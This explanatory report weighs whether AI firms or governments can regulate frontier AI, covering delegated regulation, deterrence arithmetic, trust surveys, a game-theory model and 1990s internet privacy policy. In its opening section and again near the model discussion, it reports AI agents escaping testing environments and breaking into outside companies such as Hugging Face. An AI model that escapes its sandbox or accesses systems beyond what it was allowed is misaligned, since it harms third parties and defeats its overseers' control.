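# Can AI companies or governments be trusted to regulate advanced AI?

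## The question, the positions and a test for any regulator

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier developers are the firms that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their models write software, answer questions and increasingly work as agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that developers worry most about help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems acting on their own. Autonomous action is already a practical problem. ITPro's *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (2026) describes incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which agents escaped their testing environments and breached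 outside companies, including Hugging Face, a hub where programmers share AI models.

Somebody has to decide how much testing is enough, check that developers do it, and stop those that don't. The usual candidates are the companies themselves and their governments. Some people argue that governments must act together, because no single government has authority over every developer.

### Kinds of regulation

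Self-regulation means that an industry or company writes, checks and enforces its own rules. In AI, it mostly takes the form of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty if the company breaks them. Under statutory regulation, the law sets the rules, and a public body enforces them and can impose penalties. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* explains that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants statutory regulation of frontier AI by a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, with the power to block a release.

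Delegated regulation sits in between, with a public regulator letting the regulated firms carry out some of the checks. The US delegates much of its regulation of stockbrokers to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerages must join before they can trade. FINRA is funded by industry fees, writes rules of conduct, examines its members and can fine them or bar them permanently. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, has the final say over the rules, and a punished firm can appeal to the SEC and then to the federal courts. Thomas, a law student at Harvard, wants Congress to set up the same arrangement for AI. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants roughly the same thing, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) discuss his July 2026 proposal for a standards body.

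The case for delegation rests on knowledge and speed. The firms hold the details of how their models were trained and tested, and government salaries make it hard to hire people who could interpret those details. Rules also become outdated quickly, because a standard that fits one generation of models needs heavy revision for the next. FINRA can change its rules faster than a legislature can. It can bring a minor change into force on the day it publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it.

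The usual worry about delegation is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Even without bribery, an agency that depends on those firms for its information, recruits or budget may gradually come to see things their way. Thomas concedes this risk and acknowledges that it takes a different form in AI. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body would have perhaps a dozen, each with outsized political influence. He replies that technology companies already shape policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal process with independent directors and public comment would at least make their influence visible. This is a reasonable point about lobbying, but it is less reassuring when applied to a regulator funded by its members.

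People also use "capture" for a firm that seeks strict rules to hurt its competitors. The investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of this, Fortune (2026) reported in August, arguing that Anthropic plays on fear of AI so that the government will impose rules only Anthropic can easily meet. Thomas doubts that compliance costs would keep anyone out, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power. He is probably right about frontier models, but start-ups would have more to fear if the rules were extended to smaller ones.

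Trust is an attitude people have towards an institution, which pollsters can measure, while trustworthiness is whether the institution will do what people rely on it to do. The public can distrust a competent inspectorate or trust a reckless bank until it fails, so a poll in which most Americans want the government to regulate AI is no evidence that the government would do it well. An institution may be trustworthy because of its character (it wants to do the right thing) or because of its incentives (it would lose by doing the wrong thing). Outsiders can examine an institution's incentives fairly well, but they mostly have to take its character on faith.

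### Who holds what

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the argument from character on 15 September 2026 at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe* (Martin, 2026) reports him saying that people should count on the companies to behave well "because it's the right thing" and because those running them feel how much is at stake. He added that firms would "slow down or stop" if they could not keep safety well ahead of capabilities. He also granted that people were right to be afraid. *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted safety not to depend on what rivals do.

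Altman and OpenAI have also called for government rules, so it would be unfair to treat him as a pure believer in self-regulation. Six days earlier his colleague Chris Lehane had asked for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). An OpenAI policy blueprint states that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) quotes Altman telling G7 leaders in June, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." But in October he asked for a "lighter touch", arguing that the world should accept some bad things happening in return for the benefits, as the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) noted. His September remarks make most sense as a claim about how the firms will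 behave whether or not a law is passed.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further at the same conference. According to ITPro, he said that AI needs no new laws or regulations, that safety is "an engineering problem", and that a company that isn't confident in a product should not release it. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he thinks market forces can manage the risks. He also told a meeting hosted by King Charles that lawmakers should regulate products instead of AI itself, according to *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the 2026 breaches happened during testing, so a firm that follows Huang's advice and holds back a doubtful product can still do harm while testing it. Huang did say that companies must build better test environments, but under his approach nobody outside the company would check that they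 had.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues for public oversight. In *Governing the AI Transition* (2026), he wrote that without rules, companies act unilaterally in their own interest. He admitted that legislating during technological change is risky, because lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". That September, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), he again argued that labs need to decide in the public interest. In October, in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objected that President Trump's accord with the AI companies lets them define the scope of their own oversight.

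### The sceptical argument

Some people doubt companies and governments alike. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. A developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later, and loses customers and investors to faster rivals.
2. A promise of care is therefore most expensive to keep when rivals speed up, and the developer that made the promise is free to drop it.
3. Governments act late, know less than the firms do, and face heavy lobbying from them.
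4. Governments also compete with one another, so each hesitates to slow its own developers.
5. Trust in either, then, cannot replace enforcement, meaning rules that outsiders can check and penalties that make a breach a bad bargain.

There is decent evidence for each premise. On companies, Thomas points to Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Los Angeles Times column lists cases in which regulation came late. A court in effect outlawed hydraulic gold mining in 1884, after the water jets had devastated the Sacramento Valley. The SEC was created in 1934, five years after the stock market crash. Black lung, the coal miners' disease, was familiar by the mid-nineteenth century, but federal oversight of coal dust began in 1969. Governments also compete with each other. The White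 House has played down AI risks, arguing that slowing down would give China an advantage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* (2026).

The claim that governments know too little is weaker. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the developers to write rules for AI. Congressman Ted Lieu replied that by this reasoning Congress could never pass laws on medicine, energy or airplanes (Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* reports the exchange). Lieu's argument is stronger, since legislatures create expert agencies precisely because legislators aren't experts. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues more broadly that American governments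 have successfully regulated dangerous technologies from railroads to nuclear energy, and that existing laws on defective products, negligence and consumer protection already cover AI companies. But she agrees with the sceptics that money in politics has left Congress unable to pass even popular bipartisan measures.

The argument also casts doubt on enforcement, because a government, or a body it supervises, will normally enforce the rules. If governments are slow and subject to lobbying when they write rules, they may have the same problems when they enforce them.

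### Two developers and a penalty

In a simple example of the pressure on companies, developers A and B each choose between care and haste. The numbers stand for whatever a developer values, such as profit or market position.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A is hasty** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 4 from haste and 3 from care. If B is hasty, A gets 1 from haste and 0 from care. Haste is better for A by 1 whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both choose haste and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. This is a collective action problem, in which each party gains by breaking a rule that all would be better off keeping, and it can happen even when neither developer has bad intentions.

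Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in effect disputes the numbers. He wrote after Altman's speech that any lab neglecting alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) "will fall behind", and that labs face significant liability if their models cause harm, as Martin reports. If those penalties cut the reward for haste by more than 1, labs would do better to be careful even without a regulator. That could be true of ordinary harms. Thomas has a good reply for catastrophes. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it will discount any damages beyond that amount.

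Now add a penalty of 2 for haste. If detection is certain, haste brings A 2 instead of 4 against a careful rival, and −1 instead of 1 against a hasty one. Care, at 3 and 0, wins both times. Suppose instead that the regulator catches only 40% of breaches. The expected penalty is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, haste is worth 3.2 against a careful rival and 0.2 against a hasty one, and haste wins again. The balance tips at 50% detection, where the expected penalty exactly equals the gain of 1. In general a penalty deters when

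*chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach.*

A regulator stuck at 40% detection could still deter violations by raising the penalty above 2.5. This assumes that developers weigh average outcomes and have a fair idea of the odds; a smaller penalty might deter a cautious firm. The penalty doesn't have to be a fine. In the Los Angeles Times piece *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an adviser to the nuclear industry's own safety institute observes that firms in finance, biotechnology and aviation police themselves partly because they fear that government would otherwise impose something more onerous. He suspects that the American government can no longer make that threat credibly about AI.

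If the law covers only A and detection is certain, A chooses care while B stays hasty, so A gets 0 and B gets 4. Without any law, each would have got 1, so the law leaves A one point worse off and B three points better off. A now has good reason to lobby against the law or move abroad, and A's government has reason to listen.

### Would acting together solve it?

This is where the case for international action comes in:

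1. Developers and governments cut corners largely because a rival might.
2. A penalty that covers every developer, in every country, removes that reason. Both developers in the example end with 3.
3. Governments can agree on such a penalty, because each does better under joint care than under joint haste.
4. Coordinated action can therefore succeed where a lone company or a lone government would give way.

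Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that he wants the United States, China and other countries to work together to stop it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs had signed a milder statement, which asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary.

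The logic is sound, but it takes the agreement for granted. A treaty is a promise between governments, and each government might do best if the others kept it while its own developers raced ahead. No world authority exists to enforce the penalty. Koonin, in a paper on AI regulation, counts verification (checking by someone other than the promiser that a promise is being kept) and self-interest among the hard limits on any system of AI governance. He concludes that some approaches will backfire, not that governance is impossible. Governments have an advantage over the two developers in the example because they deal with each other for decades. If they notice cheating one year, they can punish it by withholding cooperation the next.

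### Four questions

The deterrence condition yields a test that anyone can apply to a law, a company's promise or a treaty.

*Was the rule specific?* In the example, haste and care were clearly separate. Real rules often call for "adequate" testing, and no one can detect a breach if the rule doesn't make clear what counts as one.

*Could an outsider see a breach?* The chance of detection depends on access and on somebody other than the developer checking.

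*Was the expected penalty for a breach greater than the gain?* Coverage matters here too, because a developer that moves beyond the law's reach faces no penalty.

*Was the enforcer independent of the regulated?* A penalty deters nobody if the enforcer won't impose it. Suppose inspectors detect 80% of breaches, but their agency is anxious not to offend and acts on only half of those. The real chance of punishment is then 40%, which makes haste the better choice in the example. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, raises this problem by asking who selects embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that AI companies have often paid the same reviewers for testing services and hired away their staff.

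Altman's pledge to "slow down or stop" does poorly on this test. It gives no measure of safety or capability, so nobody could say when OpenAI should stop. Outsiders would see somewhat more than before, because OpenAI has agreed to admit embedded evaluators and let them publish what they find. Breaking the pledge might hurt the company's reputation somewhat but would bring no fine, and OpenAI itself would decide whether it had broken it. Altman may keep his word, but the public has only his character to go on. Brokerages, by contrast, must follow FINRA's written rules, face outside examiners and can lose their right to trade if they break the rules. FINRA's independence is more debatable because the industry pays for it, but most of its directors must come from outside the industry, and the SEC can overrule them.

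## What surveys show about public trust

Most Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI effectively, and most also doubt that companies will handle it responsibly. The best recent figures are in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), which reports a survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. In that survey, 67% had "not too much" or no confidence in "the U.S. government to regulate use of AI effectively", and 59% had as little in "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly". Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*.

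The overall share with little or no confidence in the government had risen only five points since 2024, but Democrats had replaced Republicans as the less confident party. The share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second, so the most likely explanation is that people answer partly with the president in mind. The Next Web suggests instead that the public had noticed the federal government's failure to produce a coherent AI framework. That might account for some of the Democrats' loss of confidence, but it can't explain why Republicans grew more confident. The timing also fits this explanation poorly. In March 2025, two months into Trump's term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats already had at least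 some trust in the US to regulate AI, though the new administration had hardly had time to build a record.

Views of companies shifted the same way. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally doubtful in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more doubtful. This shift is not visible in the overall figure, which stayed at 59%.

Businesses in general are trusted less than AI developers. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. This group grew up with the technology, so familiarity alone is unlikely to win the public's trust.

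### Trust across countries

In a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, Americans were the least likely to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The polling firm Ipsos ran the survey in March and April 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on the results. In the United States, 31% trusted their government, compared with an average of 54%. Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%) were just above the United States, and Great Britain was at 39%. Trust was highest in Singapore (81%) and Indonesia (76%).

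The differences between countries probably reflect how people feel about their government, or about AI, more than how well each government regulates it. Few respondents can have seen an AI inspection or know what their government does when a company breaks a rule. Singapore's government may well be good at regulating AI, but the 81% doesn't show that. People in Southeast Asia are also among the most optimistic about the technology.

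In a second survey in the Stanford report, Pew asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 53% for the EU, 37% for the US and 27% for China. Within the EU, Germans and the Dutch were among the most trusting of its ability to regulate AI, and Greeks and Italians among the least. Enforcement may vary somewhat between countries, but all four groups were judging the same institution and live under the same EU law on AI, so most of the difference must come from the respondents. The American party swing also supports this, because Democrats and Republicans were judging one federal government and moved in opposite directions.

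How much the public trusts an institution is therefore weak evidence of whether it is trustworthy. Judging that requires looking at what the institution does.

### Why pollsters get different answers

A 2025 survey seems to show much more trust in the companies. The executive summary of Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports that 50% of Americans trust technology companies on AI, 35% trust the federal government and 56% trust independent experts. Fathom surveyed 2,036 people between 28 August and 4 September 2025. It is an American organisation that promotes "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that would check and certify AI systems.

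It asked how much they trusted each of several institutions "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". The table compares the answers with those from other surveys of Americans. Pew's 2026 figure is the share with little or no confidence, so the share with some confidence is at most the remainder.

| Survey | Institution | Task | At least some trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US government | Regulate use of AI effectively | 33% at most |
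| Pew, 2025, in Stanford HAI | US government | Regulate AI effectively | 44% |
| Ipsos, 2025, in Stanford HAI | Own government | Regulate AI responsibly | 31% |
| Fathom, 2025 | Federal agencies | Ensure proper guardrails | 42% |
| Fathom, 2025 | Elected officials in Washington | Ensure proper guardrails | 35% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US companies | Develop and use AI responsibly | 41% at most |
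| Gallup, 2026 | Businesses | Use AI responsibly | 27% |
| Fathom, 2025 | Technology companies developing AI | Ensure proper guardrails | 50% |

The 35% in Fathom's summary is the figure for elected officials in Washington. Federal agencies, which would do the regulating, got 42%. Comparing companies with agencies instead of elected officials reduces the companies' lead from 15 points to 8. Companies also lead by 8 points in Pew's 2026 survey, where 59% were doubtful about companies and 67% about the government. The two surveys therefore show the same ranking and a similar gap, but different levels of trust.

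Reported levels of trust can vary widely between surveys. Ipsos and Pew both asked Americans about their government in 2025, and their results are 13 points apart. Pew asked about regulating AI "effectively", which brings competence to mind, while Ipsos asked about "responsibly", which brings motives to mind. They also used different samples and scales. Fathom's question may have raised trust in every institution on its list, because it used the word "guardrails", which describes a good outcome, and asked who could bring it about. Fathom also specified companies "that are developing AI", whereas Gallup asked about businesses of any kind, so its respondents could have been thinking of a bank or a supermarket. Comparisons within one survey, where the same people answer the same question about several institutions, deserve more weight than comparisons between surveys.

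Fathom has an interest in the answer because trust in independent experts is its main argument for the bodies it promotes. That doesn't make its data wrong, and it deserves credit for publishing the question and the full table, but the interest shows in the presentation. Fathom claims in its summary that Americans trust independent experts "far more than government or industry", though the lead over industry is six points. The questionnaire also described the experts favorably, as "independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest", and few people oppose independence or the public interest. The experts also had the advantage of never having regulated AI, so they have had no chance to fail at it. A fairer test would describe the same body to half the sample in neutral terms, or name who would pay for it.

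British respondents were less favourable towards experts when asked about leaving decisions to them. TechRound reports a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults for Nesta, an innovation charity, on the use of AI in public services. Only 20% wanted to leave decisions about this to technical specialists, while 52% wanted the public involved beforehand, so people may trust experts' advice without wanting them to decide.

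### Wanting rules and voting for them

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, despite public distrust of government. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult US citizens conducted between 17 February and 20 March 2026. It found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% "too much". "Too little" was the majority view among Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%). Even among those who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% said "too little".

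Annenberg's fieldwork began on the same day as Pew's, and both pollsters count leaners with the parties, so their results can be roughly combined. If 77% of Democrats want more regulation and 74% have little or no confidence in the government as a regulator, at least 51% must hold both views (77 + 74 − 100). Allowing for sampling error, about half of Democrats or more therefore want more regulation from a government they don't trust to regulate. These views are consistent, because a person can want stricter rules and still doubt that the government will enforce them well.

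The overlap is even larger in Britain. TechRound also reports polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society. In that polling, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. If everyone answered both questions, at least 73% hold both views. They seem to want a public body that has power over the companies and that ministers can't pressure.

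Some of this demand is weak, though. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an American survey, asked people in all 50 states whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, and offered "not sure" as an answer. Stanford HAI reports that 41% said not far enough and 27% too far, which leaves about a third who weren't sure. Annenberg's three published answers account for nearly everyone, although its question was about what the government had already done. Many people say they have no opinion when pollsters make that easy. People also give up nothing by telling an interviewer that there should be more rules. Support for a regulator with enforcement powers would presumably be lower if the question mentioned higher prices or slower products.

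Voting is a stricter test of how much people care about AI, because voters have to weigh it against other issues. In NBC's exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, a total of 56% (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) conclude in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy".

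That reading is too generous, because voters could call any number of issues a major factor. Roughly nine in ten said government corruption was one, and about as many said the cost of living was, according to exit poll results that CBS News (2026) published. When voters had to pick a single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that an NBC poll in October found only 3% naming AI data centres as the country's top issue. Both results can be true, because an issue can matter to most voters but be the top issue for very few.

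CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also puts the share who called data centres a major factor at over half, but this is probably not separate confirmation. The main networks and the Associated Press shared a single poll by the research firm SSRS in 2025 (CBS News, 2025), and SSRS again polled voters for several news outlets in 2026, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026).

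A bigger problem is that the sources differ on what the question was about. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes its subject as "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. Someone angry about an electricity bill would count under either description, but someone who worried about AI helping to make a bioweapon and had no view on data centres might count only under the first. According to Reason, voters' main concern about data centres is the price of electricity. If so, much of the 56% has little to do with the safety of frontier models.

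Voters went against the industry on all but one or two of 41 local measures to restrict data centres. It is less clear that the issue moved votes between candidates. Reason, which argues that data centres did matter, concedes that Democrats who focused their advertising on them tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Its explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer separated the candidates. That is plausible, and it applies to AI regulation more broadly. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the defeated Democratic candidate of 2024, would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump, respondents answered "about the same" most often for AI regulation (24%). Voters who want more regulation put little pressure on politicians if they can't tell which party would provide it.

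### Can trust make AI safer?

Companies and governments often treat public trust in AI as something to build up. The reasoning is that if people trusted AI more, they would use it more, and developers would have a reputation to protect. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) modeled this idea mathematically in *Trust AI Regulation?* and found that it works only when trust is conditional.

The model uses evolutionary game theory, which doesn't require anyone to be perfectly rational. People try things, and over time they copy whoever is doing better. Each round brings together one member from each of three groups: users, developers and regulators.

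- The user either trusts the AI system and adopts it, or stays away and gets nothing. A safe system benefits the user. An unsafe one brings a smaller benefit or does harm.
- The developer either pays the extra cost of following the safety rules or skips it. It earns money only if the user adopts.
- The regulator either pays to monitor and enforce or doesn't bother. It receives funding only if the user adopts. When it catches an unsafe developer it imposes a punishment, which costs the regulator a little more.

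Safety pays for the developer when

*share of users who trust × share of regulators who enforce × punishment > cost of safety.*

This is the deterrence condition from the first section, with the chance of punishment split into two parts. Suppose safety costs 1 and the punishment is 3. If every user trusts, developers do better by being safe as long as more than a third of regulators enforce.

When users trust unconditionally, the failure starts with the regulators, who receive the same funding whether or not they do their job. Enforcement only adds to their costs, so regulators that neglect it always do better than those that don't. Neglect spreads until nobody enforces the rules, and developers then drop safety too. Raising the fines doesn't help, because nobody imposes them. Users keep using unsafe AI if it is still better than nothing, but eventually give up on AI if it does them real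 harm.

*Rewarding good regulators.* Alalawi and colleagues first try a government bonus for each unsafe developer that a regulator catches. Enforcement now pays when

*share of users who trust × share of developers who are unsafe × (bonus − cost of punishing) > cost of enforcing.*

Suppose every user trusts, enforcing costs the regulator 0.5, punishing an unsafe developer costs another 0.5, and the bonus for catching one is 2.5. The regulator nets 2 per catch, so it gains from enforcing only while more than 25% of developers are unsafe. Below that share, regulators enforce less and more developers become unsafe again, so the share tends to circle around 25%. A bonus of 4.5 would halve that figure, but no bonus would bring it to zero, because regulators earn the bonus only when there are unsafe developers to catch.

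Users will accept this arrangement if the risk is modest. With three safe systems for every unsafe one, they benefit on average from trusting unless an unsafe system does more than three times as much harm as a safe one does good. The arrangement might be fine for a photo editor, but it would be terrible for models that could help somebody build a weapon. Part of the problem is that the bonus is for catching offenders, so an inspectorate that deterred everybody from breaking the rules would earn nothing extra. A government could instead pay for low accident rates, but it would then have to work out whether those rates were due to good regulation or luck.

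*Trusting only good regulators.* In the other version, each regulator has a public reputation, and users refuse any AI system whose regulator has a bad one, so a lazy regulator loses its funding. If the funding is 2, enforcing costs 0.5, all users follow this rule and all developers are safe, a diligent regulator keeps 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and a lazy one gets nothing. Unlike the bonus, this incentive remains when all developers are safe, so full safety can last. This works only if the funding exceeds the cost of enforcing and the punishment exceeds the cost of safety.

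It is harder to get there from a bad start. If every developer is unsafe and there is no bonus, a diligent regulator gains 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 whenever it meets a discerning user, but loses 0.5 to enforcement in any case. More than a third of users must be discerning for diligence to leave the regulator better off. With fewer, the system can stay stuck with lazy regulators and unsafe products.

Later work reaches a similar conclusion about trust in AI companies. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as checking on a partner less often, and models users and developers who deal with each other repeatedly. In this model, developers can shift more and more risk onto users who trust them completely. Easy checking keeps developers honest and helps users judge how much to trust them.

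The conditional version assumes that users know how good each regulator is, and the surveys cast doubt on this. People's confidence in the federal government moved by up to 20 points when the president changed, in opposite directions depending on their party. If users reward regulators for belonging to the right party, a regulator gains little by being diligent. Published inspection results could help if people read and believe them.

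The model also treats trust and use as one decision, but Americans separate them. About half use AI chatbots, while two-thirds have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. The Next Web reports that 60% of those who don't use chatbots told Pew they weren't interested. There is little sign of the boycott that is supposed to discipline regulators. The funding mechanism is also questionable. Private auditors, which Alalawi and colleagues partly have in mind, may lose income when customers leave, but a government agency gets its budget from a legislature. Voters would have to discipline an agency, and so far they have shown more interest in data centres.

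The model omits lobbying and rival countries, but its most serious omission for frontier AI is harm to bystanders. In the model, a user who stays away from an AI system scores zero and is perfectly safe. That is roughly true of a bad chatbot, but refusing to use an AI system gives no protection against a cyberattack or an epidemic that somebody else launches with its help. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face without anyone there having to trust them first.

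## Internet privacy and platforms in the United States since 1996

The commercial internet is the closest precedent for trusting a young digital industry to regulate itself. In the 1990s, as with AI today, companies understood the technology better than officials did, and the US government worried that early rules would hold back growth. The Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997) made private-sector leadership its first principle. On privacy, the administration backed self-regulation but warned that it would reconsider if companies failed to protect people. The threat of an unwelcome law was, in effect, the penalty for neglecting privacy.

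### Section 230

Congress had already removed one large source of lawsuits with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provides. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not the website. The law also protects services that remove material in good faith. Services can still face federal criminal charges and copyright claims, and since 2018 some claims about sex trafficking.

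Two court rulings prompted Section 230. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter that it hadn't reviewed. In 1995 a New York court held that its rival Prodigy could be liable for an anonymous post about the brokerage Stratton Oakmont, because Prodigy screened its message boards. A service that screened posts therefore risked more liability than one that didn't. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to remove this incentive not to moderate.

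The law succeeded in this, but courts read it broadly. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that AOL kept its protection even after a man had told it about defamatory posts. Platforms could now moderate posts or ignore complaints with little legal risk. The penalty for leaving a harmful post online was usually zero, so under the deterrence condition even the smallest gain was enough reason to leave it up. Platforms still removed a great deal of material because advertisers and users disliked it, but they chose what to remove based on their commercial interests.

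Section 230 covers what users post but not what companies do with users' data. The government relied on the companies' promises about how they would handle that data.

### Checking the websites

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, tested those promises by sending its staff to look at websites. It used four "fair information practices" that government bodies in the United States, Canada and Europe had developed since 1973:

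- *Notice:* the site tells people what it collects and how it will use it.
- *Choice:* people can refuse further uses, such as marketing or passing the data on.
- *Access:* people can see the data about them and contest errors.
- *Security:* the site takes reasonable steps to protect the data.

The FTC also considered enforcement essential, meaning a reliable way of punishing breaches.

In March 1998, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff visited 1,402 sites in six samples. *Privacy Online* (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998) reported that 92% of the 674 sites in the general sample collected personal information, but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. Even a line such as "Click here to be on our mailing list" counted as a disclosure. Only about 2% of the sites that collected information had a full privacy policy. Among the 111 most popular sites, 71% disclosed something,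 which may be partly because their owners knew from press reports that the FTC would be checking them.

The FTC repeated the survey in early 2000. It drew 335 sites at random from those with at least 39,000 visitors a month, and separately examined 91 of the 100 busiest. The table combines the 1998 figures with those in the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000). The rows on the four practices cover only sites that collected identifying information.

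| | Random sample | Most popular sites |
|---|---|---|
| Any privacy disclosure, 1998 | 14% | 71% |
| Any privacy disclosure, 2000 | 88% | 100% |
| Notice and choice, 2000 | 41% | 60% |
| All four practices, at least in part, 2000 | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed a privacy seal, 2000 | 8% | 45% |

The jump from 14% to 88% exaggerates the progress, because the 1998 sample included small sites that the 2000 sample left out. The most popular sites are a fairer comparison, and they improved from 71% to 100%.

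Most companies said something about privacy but did not promise much. Four in five sites in the random sample fell short on at least one practice, even though the scoring was generous. A site passed on access if it let people correct an email address, and on security if it made a single statement about it. Some companies promised not to share data without consent but obtained that consent through a pre-ticked box.

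These scores cover only what companies said, because the staff couldn't see what happened to the data after collection. They could, however, directly detect cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site. They found that 57% of the sites in the random sample let outside companies place cookies, and only 22% of those sites told their visitors.

### Why no law followed

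In 1998 the FTC asked Congress for a privacy law for children only, and in 1999 a majority of its commissioners wanted to give industry more time. But in May 2000 it voted 3–2 to recommend a law that would require consumer websites to follow the four practices, with an agency to write the detailed rules. Its main argument was that some leading companies had adopted good standards, but the rest showed little sign of following them.

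The FTC's powers were also too narrow. It could act against "unfair" or "deceptive" practices, which in privacy cases mostly meant that a company had broken its promises. It generally couldn't require a company to make any. A site with no privacy policy was therefore harder to prosecute than one with a good policy that it sometimes broke.

Commissioner Orson Swindle voted against the report. He called it "embarrassingly flawed" in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* and objected to the government prescribing all four practices. Thomas Leary dissented only in part. In *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), he worried that people could think a site protected their privacy well merely because it mentioned privacy, and he favoured a law requiring better disclosure. So four of the five commissioners wanted some kind of legislation.

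A Senate committee held a hearing on the report, and FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest* describes support in Congress for at least setting standards of notice. But George W. Bush became president in 2001, and Timothy Muris, his choice to chair the FTC, said that October that it was too soon for a general privacy law and promised to enforce existing laws more vigorously instead. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress was also more interested in security than in limiting data collection. A Senate committee approved an online privacy bill in 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it.

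By the FTC's assessment, the industry had failed the test the government set in 1997, but Congress never passed the threatened law. So a company deciding in 2002 how much to spend on privacy had little reason to fear another warning.

### Privacy seals

The industry tried to address the enforcement problem with privacy seals, badges that a website could display if it met a certifier's standards. TRUSTe was the best-known certifier, and by 2000 more than 1,200 sites had its seal. Of the 27 sites in the FTC's random sample that displayed any seal, only about half at least partly followed all four practices.

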